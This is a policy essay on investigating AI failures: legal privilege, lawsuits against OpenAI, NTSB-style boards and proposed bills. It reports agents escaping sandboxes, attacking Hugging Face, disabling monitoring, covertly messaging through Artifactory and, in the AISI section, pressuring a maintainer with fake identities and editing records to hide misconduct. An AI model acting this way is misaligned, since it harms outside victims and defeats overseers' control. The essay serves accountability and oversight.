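American law has two main protections for internal inquiries. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers to questions from their company's lawyers. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. An opponent can sometimes obtain this material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent, though lawyers' opinions are much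 harder to obtain.

Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that she let a test continue, an opponent can't demand the lawyer's notes but can ask the engineer under oath whether she let it continue.

An agent's transcript is therefore unlikely to be privileged, because the company would have stored it anyway, and sending it to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. Resampling experiments that lawyers order for a defence have a much better claim to protection. Unfortunately, those experiments may explain the behaviour better than the transcript does. A plaintiff could make a strong case for substantial need by arguing that only the developer can run the model.

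In a joint inquiry, a company that shows a lawyer's memo to an outside investigator such as METR will probably lose attorney-client privilege over it, though work-product protection is harder to lose this way. The company's lawyers therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold their analysis from outside investigators, even when the engineers would happily share it. A plaintiff could also subpoena the investigators for their notes and unredacted report.

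### The Capital One report

In 2019 the American bank Capital One discovered that an intruder had taken data on about 106 million people. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the security company Mandiant agreed to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Customers who sued the bank asked for Mandiant's report. On May 26, 2020, Magistrate Judge John Anderson of the federal court in eastern Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order a month later.

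Anderson concluded that the bank would have obtained a substantially similar report even if nobody had been likely to sue. Capital One already had Mandiant on retainer for this kind of work, and the new agreement described much the same services. The bank first paid from that retainer, which it had classed as a business expense rather than a legal one. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

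Companies can run two inquiries, one for the business and one for the lawyers. The retailer Target did this after a 2013 breach, and a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the lawyers' work. With two inquiries, though, the people repairing the system may get the less detailed report. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted more than sixty interviews for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often told breach investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. This is probably the best evidence that fear of litigation makes it harder to learn from failures, although it comes from data breaches, not AI failures.

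A judge applying Anderson's test to CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI's lawyers would ask whether OpenAI needed the same work for its own purposes. It probably did, because CrowdStrike also helped identify what the company should change.

### What Cruise did not tell regulators

A company can also publish what its lawyers find. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The boards of both companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024.

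Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Exponent, an engineering firm, handled the technical questions and found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still.

The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff planned to play a video without describing what it showed. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal regulator.

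Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The firm's timeline was detailed and damaging to its client, but its judgement of intent was milder than the one Cruise later accepted. Readers of a report commissioned by an AI company should probably trust its timeline more than its judgement of intent.

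Cruise also had a special reason to be candid by January. California had suspended its driverless permits in October, and the company needed regulators' trust to get its cars back on the road. An AI company whose product is still on sale has less to gain from admitting fault.

### Questions from Congress

Officials began asking OpenAI for its records soon after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, directed the company to keep everything relating to the intrusion. Even without being told to, American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Litigation helps investigators in this respect by overriding the usual deletion schedules.

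Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent his 16 questions on September 9. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), he asked why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing rogue activity and what it had done to keep agents away from personal data. He also asked for a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. METR and Redwood could not investigate most of this under the terms they had accepted.

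Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless" and relied heavily on the outside team's findings. But the team did not determine when OpenAI had learned of the agents' behaviour, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes. The June decision to let the test continue, recorded in OpenAI's own technical report, is better evidence for his charge. Hawley also complained that the outside team could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. OpenAI's restrictive terms thus gave him another reason to investigate.

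The senator set a deadline of October 1. OpenAI replied publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. The reply did not answer his request for earlier incidents. House members had asked for internal incident logs by August 24 and received only some of them, a week late. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

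OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing on September 30, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, appeared and summarised the outside team's findings, calling the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of the agents' efforts to cheat undetected. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he wrote that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed from AI systems.

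Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about incidents, while Hawley returned repeatedly to making developers pay. Although a senator can want both, a company that expects to pay for incidents has a reason to resist publishing more about them.

Unlike a subpoena, a letter from a senator does not compel anyone to answer. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoenas from January 3, 2027, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Congress has long maintained that it need not honour attorney-client privilege, though companies dispute this. A determined committee might therefore try to obtain documents that a court would let OpenAI withhold.

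### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other people's systems without authorisation. It also alleges that unsafe development and testing amount to a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

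Besides the Hugging Face attack, the complaint covers agents taking administrator control of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and models obtaining non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state also cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI and counts losses of control, which may not all have been cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in his announcement.

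Some of the other evidence came from OpenAI too. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both appeared after California had subpoenaed the company, so the threat of legal action evidently did not stop OpenAI from publishing damaging findings, though outsiders cannot tell what it decided not to publish.

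Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had described it as the product of an outlier scenario. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can foresee that agents will escape from a weak sandbox without predicting the combination of circumstances that leads to the escape. The early alerts, and what managers knew of them, are more relevant to Bonta's argument than any experiment on the model.

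The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so far the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement. A million such people would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. OpenAI's past assurances about safety may therefore expose it to larger penalties than the number of incidents it admits.

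OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent report and the company's framework for reporting misalignment. Other labs have had incidents, but none has disclosed an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents, so his complaint of unfair treatment is fairly weak. His point about publication is stronger, because if a court gives a company no credit for disclosing its failures, competitors will have less reason to disclose theirs.

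The state says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, including those who let the test continue. If OpenAI settles early, the public may never see their answers.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and seeks no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

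Florida's claims against OpenAI include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida also sued Altman personally. By November, at least eight other states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. These cases depend on conversations with customers, which raise different problems of proof.

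### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

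Adam's parents found the chats on his phone, so they did not have to depend on OpenAI for the transcript. In November 2025 OpenAI responded that they had quoted the chats selectively, and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It filed fuller records under seal to protect his privacy, so the public cannot judge whether the quotations were fair. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and argues that he had thought about suicide long before he used it and had evaded its safeguards.

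An engineering inquiry could make progress without settling that dispute. Investigators could use resampling to measure how often the model gave a dangerous answer and whether a stronger safeguard reduced the rate. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That weakness was enough to justify a repair, regardless of what had happened in this case.

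A court has to decide a case about one person. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) explains that the plaintiff in a negligence claim must generally prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and that the failure caused the injury. In California, the conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, though not necessarily the only cause. Suppose the original model gave a dangerous answer in 20% of replayed conversations and a safer model did so in 2%. This would be good evidence of a defect, but it would not show what Adam would have done after a different answer, because no one can replay his reactions.

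The court will also need evidence that engineers might never collect, such as the dead man's medical history and what he told friends. This makes litigation intrusive for a grieving family, and the evidence may not help prevent the next death.

OpenAI released its excessively flattering update two weeks after Adam died, so its admission about that update does not describe the version he used. The admission might still help show how OpenAI weighed engagement against safety. In September 2025 Bonta said that OpenAI needed to analyse how the death had happened "and make sure it doesn't happen again", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). If OpenAI wrote an honest analysis of that kind, the parents' lawyers would probably ask for it first.

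### A safe harbour for disclosure

Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for companies that report their failures. American law already gives companies a little protection of this kind. A plaintiff usually cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. But many courts do not extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair, and California does not apply it to strict liability claims over defective products.

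Aviation has a more generous arrangement. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI would have covered OpenAI's June discovery that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but not the attack on Hugging Face. That seems about right, because hearing about failures before they hurt someone would help most.

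The main objection to a safe harbour for companies that report failures is that a company could understate a serious problem and then claim protection for all of it. Cruise, for example, reported its 2023 San Francisco crash promptly but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Any safe harbour should therefore lapse if the company omits a fact it knew. It should also reduce only government penalties, so that victims keep their right to compensation. A regulator would need enough access to discover omissions, because otherwise it could not enforce the disclosure condition.

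Liability rules also affect how candid companies are. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy plan a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, it would make companies liable for agents they designed recklessly and let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. An internal report about dangerous behaviour would then be evidence that the company knew, so a company might prefer not to commission one.

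LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed strict liability when a cyber incident involving AI causes serious injury or death. Under strict liability, a company would have to prevent the harm or pay for it regardless of what it knew, so it would gain less by staying ignorant. This is a good argument for Ohm's approach, but causation would remain difficult to prove in cases like Raine, and a report that helped prove it would still be costly to the company.

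### Separating facts from blame

Another remedy is to have separate bodies investigate the facts and assign blame, and to limit how the body assigning blame can use the investigators' conclusions. American law, for example, keeps official crash reports out of damages suits. Similarly, under a 2005 federal law, plaintiffs generally cannot obtain the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, though they can still obtain the patient's medical record.

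Hospitals in Kentucky and Florida have tried to protect incident reports that state law already required them to make, and courts in both states refused to extend the protection to those reports. An AI company might similarly try to hide everything embarrassing by sending it to a protected inquiry.

Keeping an inquiry's conclusions out of court would also hurt victims more in AI than in aviation. After a plane crash, a family's experts can often examine the wreckage and reach their own conclusions. After an AI failure, the developer may have withdrawn the model involved, leaving victims with no way to replace the inquiry's findings. If lawmakers bar those findings from court, they should also require the developer to preserve the model and let both sides' experts test it under a confidentiality order.

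### Protecting staff who speak

Neither remedy helps an engineer who thinks the company's account is false. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents and forbids them from retaliating against some employees who raise concerns. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

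SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them over their communications with such evaluators. Even if they are right, the law might give them little help. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate that he had resigned partly "so I could speak more freely". Resigning is of limited use to an inquiry, because someone who leaves loses access to new evidence.

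Lawmakers could add investigators in a formal inquiry to the list of people to whom employees can report with legal protection. Companies would object that staff might hand over trade secrets or customers' conversations, or that an employee who caused the failure could report it to avoid dismissal. The first problem is manageable if the law requires recipients to keep the material confidential. To address the second, the law could forbid the company from punishing an employee for reporting, but let it discipline the employee for causing the failure if it can prove it would have done so without the report.

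## Giving a public body the lead

In American aviation, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately, so investigators do not have to wait for an employee to come forward. The board can demand records, question staff under oath and take charge of the wreckage. No American agency does this for AI. METR worked by invitation, and the states suing OpenAI are trying to prove that the company broke the law.

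### How the NTSB works

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and separated it in 1974, because the board might have to criticise the department. Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* quotes the law's requirement that such an agency be "totally separate and independent from any other". The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, according to the Associated Press's *A quick guide to the NTSB* (2025).

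After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board planned separate working groups on engines, aircraft structures, air traffic control and other subjects, including one on the crews' training, fatigue and workload. An AI inquiry could divide the work similarly, with one group reading transcripts, another rerunning the model and another examining managers' decisions.

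The board's staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause. *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide from the crop-dusting trade association NAAA, explains that the board is not supposed to decide who is legally to blame. But a probable cause can still be very uncomfortable for a company. In 2025 the board found that a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet because Boeing had not properly trained, guided and supervised its factory workers.

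The NTSB cannot make rules or impose fines for unsafe conduct. It can only issue recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any, but private companies can ignore the ones they receive. In 2017 the board asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using automated steering in conditions it was not designed for. Five replied, but Tesla had not done so by February 2020, when the board was finishing its inquiry into another fatal crash involving Tesla's automated steering.

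Federal law forbids using any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages from the accident. Courts do admit its staff's factual reports, and investigators can testify about what they observed, though they can't give opinions on the cause. A victim's lawyer can therefore use the speed that investigators measured but has to hire an expert to explain the crash. This division could work for AI if the factual report included the results of every resampling experiment, since victims could seldom run the model themselves.

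### Manufacturers as parties

The NTSB's aviation office has about 120 people and handles more than 1,200 events a year, so it needs outside help, much of which comes through the party system. A company whose staff or products were involved in an accident can become a party and send engineers to assist. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, is always a party. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party in the investigation.

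Each party agrees not to withhold information from the board. A party's engineers help collect and check the facts, and the party may propose conclusions in writing, but it takes no part in the board's analysis or vote. The roles were nearly reversed in OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood, where the outsiders took part at OpenAI's invitation.

The party system works only if manufacturers are honest about their own products. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, and the NTSB traced the explosion to a fuel tank. Investigators did not learn until 1999 that Boeing had completed a study in 1980 of overheating near the same tank in a military version of the plane. RAND, a research institute, reviewed the party system in 2000. Featherston and Sterman quote its warning that conflicts of interest "may jeopardize, or be perceived to jeopardize, the integrity of the NTSB investigation".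 RAND wanted the board to make more use of experts from universities and government laboratories.

In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. Tesla published details from the car's records and blamed the driver for not paying attention. In April the National Transportation Safety Board removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing information before investigators had checked it, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In its final report, the board blamed both the driver's distraction and the limitations of Autopilot, and criticised how Tesla monitored drivers' attention.

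Boeing broke similar rules in June 2024 by discussing the Alaska Airlines inquiry with reporters. It remained a party to the inquiry, but the board cut off its access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing.

Neither dispute stopped the inquiry, because the NTSB still had legal powers over the company. METR and Redwood would have had to stop investigating if OpenAI had withdrawn its consent. Legal powers cannot recover records that do not exist, however. Boeing told the board that it could find no paperwork for the removal of the panel that later blew out, and that it had overwritten the factory's security video. It kept such video for 30 days, as long as Anthropic kept most transcripts by default in 2025.

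### A death in Tempe

The NTSB has already investigated a fatal failure of an AI system. On March 18, 2018, a car testing Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the history of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an emergency, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

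Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. When Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with that braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The employee had been watching a television programme on her phone, and the board identified her distraction as the probable cause. But it found that Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, had cut the crew in each car from two to one, and had seldom checked the recordings of its operators. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and criticised Arizona for weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber, and the employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The safety inquiry therefore revealed much more about the company's conduct than the criminal case did.

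This is an excellent precedent for investigating how a company managed its tests, but a weaker one for explaining an AI agent's motives. The fatal pause came from a rule that someone at Uber had written and investigators could find, whereas nobody wrote a rule telling Mythos 5 to treat the internet as a simulation.

### A board without subpoenas

The United States tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021, brought together federal officials and executives from companies such as Google and Palo Alto Networks. It had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate.

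Its April 2024 report on Microsoft nevertheless concluded that the company had an inadequate security culture and had suffered a preventable intrusion. Hackers linked to China had stolen a signing key and used it to get into email accounts, including the US commerce secretary's. Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of the key in September 2023. It told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected its public post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. So a public body without legal powers can sometimes get a developer to correct its account, at least if the developer sells as much to the government as Microsoft does.

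The board's choice of cases and legal basis were weak. Biden's order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through a supplier's software. The board instead reviewed a different flaw and never published an inquiry into SolarWinds. Its industry members could also have competing interests, and Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair, took no part in the review of Microsoft.

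In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its Cyber Safety Review Board while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The department named no replacements in the months that followed. Australia has since set up a similar board under an act of parliament that lets the chair demand documents from companies that do not supply them voluntarily. An AI investigator should follow the Australian model.

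### What Congress is considering

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator that can compel documents and testimony and has staff who can examine the AI systems. As Common Dreams reports, they would let it bring in outside experts such as METR. To reassure developers, they would allow an inquiry only when clear triggers are met and would confine it to the incident. One agency would have priority so that a company would not face several identical inquiries, and the law would protect certain confidential information.

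Confining an inquiry to the incident is sensible if "the incident" includes its causes. Otherwise a developer's lawyers could argue that the agents' message board in May, and the training before it, fell outside an incident that lasted from July 11 to 13. The law should let investigators examine any cause of the incident and earlier failures of the same kind.

Three larger bills were under consideration in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have models tested and the government could block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no separate body for investigating incidents.

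The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing a public body that could lead an investigation. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Evaluators already working inside a company could begin asking questions within hours of a failure.

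Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, he had endorsed placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill and the FRONTIER Act would both leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

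The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would require any developer that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model to report incidents, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis posted on LessWrong. That version would also have stopped states from adding their own reporting duties. Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, has since proposed to keep state laws that protect people better.

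All three bills would make the same agency, or organisations working under it, responsible for checking models in advance. If a model that the Commerce Department had cleared then attacked a hospital, the department would have a reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve its own tests. Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid such conflicts. Congress could keep the SAFE AI Act's evaluators and still give serious incidents to a separate investigator, who would question the evaluators and everyone else involved.

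The definition of an incident also needs care. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack and Anthropic's four cases all began in tests, so the bill could miss most of the summer's break-ins, which prompted it.

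None of this is likely to help soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would have until July 2028. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. A White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. If each company chooses and pays its own auditors, those auditors will have much the same incentives as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

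### European and British investigators

The European Commission has the strongest powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents from a company and evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying. It can appoint independent experts and require the company to provide API access or source code. In principle, it could order the kind of reruns that METR and Redwood could not do on OpenAI's research model.

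However, the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company will be more guarded with an investigator who can fine it, and its engineers may be too. The same documents could support both an explanation of the failure and a penalty, but a body like the NTSB has a better chance of getting candid interviews.

Britain has created this kind of investigator for one use of AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents involving self-driving cars, with legal powers to gather evidence and no duty to assign blame. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body could examine a diagnostic tool that failed in a hospital. It can also demand information, and it generally keeps what staff tell it confidential. Neither could investigate a general-purpose AI agent that broke into a software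 company.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over Grok's sexualised images. Ofcom can compel evidence and impose large fines, but it is investigating whether X broke its duties under online safety law. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has the most relevant technical knowledge but no legal power to demand anything from a developer.

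| Body | Can it compel evidence? | Can it punish or regulate companies for unsafe conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes, for transport accidents | No |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, until 2025 | No | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes, through the Commission |
| British inspectors of automated vehicles | Yes, once appointed | No |
| Ofcom | Yes, under online safety law | Yes |
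| AISI | No | No |
| Arnold and Llerena's investigator | Yes | Not part of the reported proposal |

### When the public body causes the incident

AISI itself became the subject of an inquiry in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

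About 21% of AISI's runs of Mythos 5 went wrong (9 of 43), compared with 3% of its runs of Sol (1 of 35). The difference is less convincing than it looks because the bad runs were not independent of one another. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub for others to use, and later agents found and used them, so a single persistent agent may account for much of the total.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files directly to real people in an attempt to get them or their AI coding tools to run the files. A human reviewer rejected the code.

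The unsanctioned activity started on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, and AISI quickly published its account, about a week later.

AISI was candid about its mistakes in the account. Some prompts were set up wrongly and led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, had not monitored the tests as they ran, and had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also acknowledged that the agent misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the faulty prompts could not fully explain the misbehavior.

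Even so, AISI was reporting on itself. It called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and wrote that it had found the behaviour through its own procedures. That is accurate, but by then its agents had been pursuing strangers for up to three days. It also wrote that the incident happened in a controlled evaluation, which is a generous description because the test reached real people's inboxes. AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently, but was still working out the scope of that review when it published.

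A public body may also have something to hide. In this case, one wrote the prompts, opened the connection and held the transcripts, so it was in much the same position as OpenAI. Any law creating an AI investigator should therefore cover government laboratories and outside testers as well as companies.

### How far AI resembles aviation

Unlike a plane crash, an agent copying a database may go unnoticed, and a developer that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the German wiki. An investigator that waited for public disasters would miss many of the failures from which engineers could learn most. The investigator would need compulsory reports, and probably the right to search a sample of a developer's logs without a known incident. Such searches would go further than Arnold and Llerena's triggers and would give the government access to many private conversations. Sampling only internal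 tests would avoid most of the privacy problem.

Air accident investigators can also lay out the pieces of an aircraft and test the metal to find the part that failed. A model's weights are just as available if the developer keeps them, but no engineer can pick out the weight that caused a failure. AI investigators do have the advantage of being able to rerun a decision under different conditions. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's decision many times with the evidence changed, whereas nobody can test what a dead pilot would have done with a clearer warning.

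Aviation inquiries don't always find a cause either. Featherston and Sterman describe the crash that killed the lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece near Buffalo in 2020. NTSB staff cited the pandemic and did not travel to the scene. They examined the wreckage about six weeks later. The board concluded that Barnes had lost control "for undetermined reasons". An AI investigator should be equally free to say publicly that it does not know why a model acted as it did.

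Aircraft designs last for decades, so a finding about one can protect passengers for years, but AI models change within weeks or months. The NTSB often takes one to two years to complete an inquiry. At that pace, a report on Mythos 5's July attack would appear between the summers of 2027 and 2028, and Anthropic had already developed two successors by November 2026. By the time the report appeared, its findings about the model might be mainly of historical interest. Its findings about the company would stay useful for longer, because a developer that switches off a safeguard or ignores an alert can do the same with the next model.

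### Could a government do this well?

A public body can publish early findings and close simpler cases while it works on a slow final report. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary account within a few weeks, and it can issue urgent recommendations before it has determined the cause. Within six weeks of the Washington collision, it asked the FAA to restrict helicopter flights near the airport. It also decides how much work each accident deserves, and aims to finish the simplest cases within six months, mostly from a desk. An investigator of AI failures could name the affected systems and the unsafe settings early, while its staff continued to study the model.

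Finding those staff would be harder. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000, well under half of METR's top advertised salary. Congress already lets some financial regulators pay above the usual scale, and it could let the public body leading these investigations do the same. The total cost need not be large. In 2024 Congress authorised $738 million over five years for the whole NTSB, or about $148 million a year.

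There is some evidence that governments can attract capable people. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, and that it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By late September AISI was also testing whether newer models would attack software projects without permission. It found that GPT-6 Astra did so in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

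A small agency would still depend on the developer's engineers, as the NTSB depends on Boeing's. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The agency could reduce its dependence by keeping a few specialists from METR and universities under contract. They should be able to start within a day, without waiting for the developer to approve them.

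Developers would worry about handing model weights and training methods to the state. The NTSB's treatment of cockpit recordings offers a reasonable compromise. The agency cannot release the recordings, but it must publish the parts of a transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. An AI investigator could examine weights on the developer's premises and publish only the passages and figures that support its findings. The company could object to a disclosure, but the investigator would decide.

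A public body's security clearances can help an investigation. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). He is probably right about incidents that involve classified systems. But a government may have its own reasons to hide a failure, especially if its intelligence agencies use the model, so at least one congressional committee should receive the full report, even when the public gets a shorter one.

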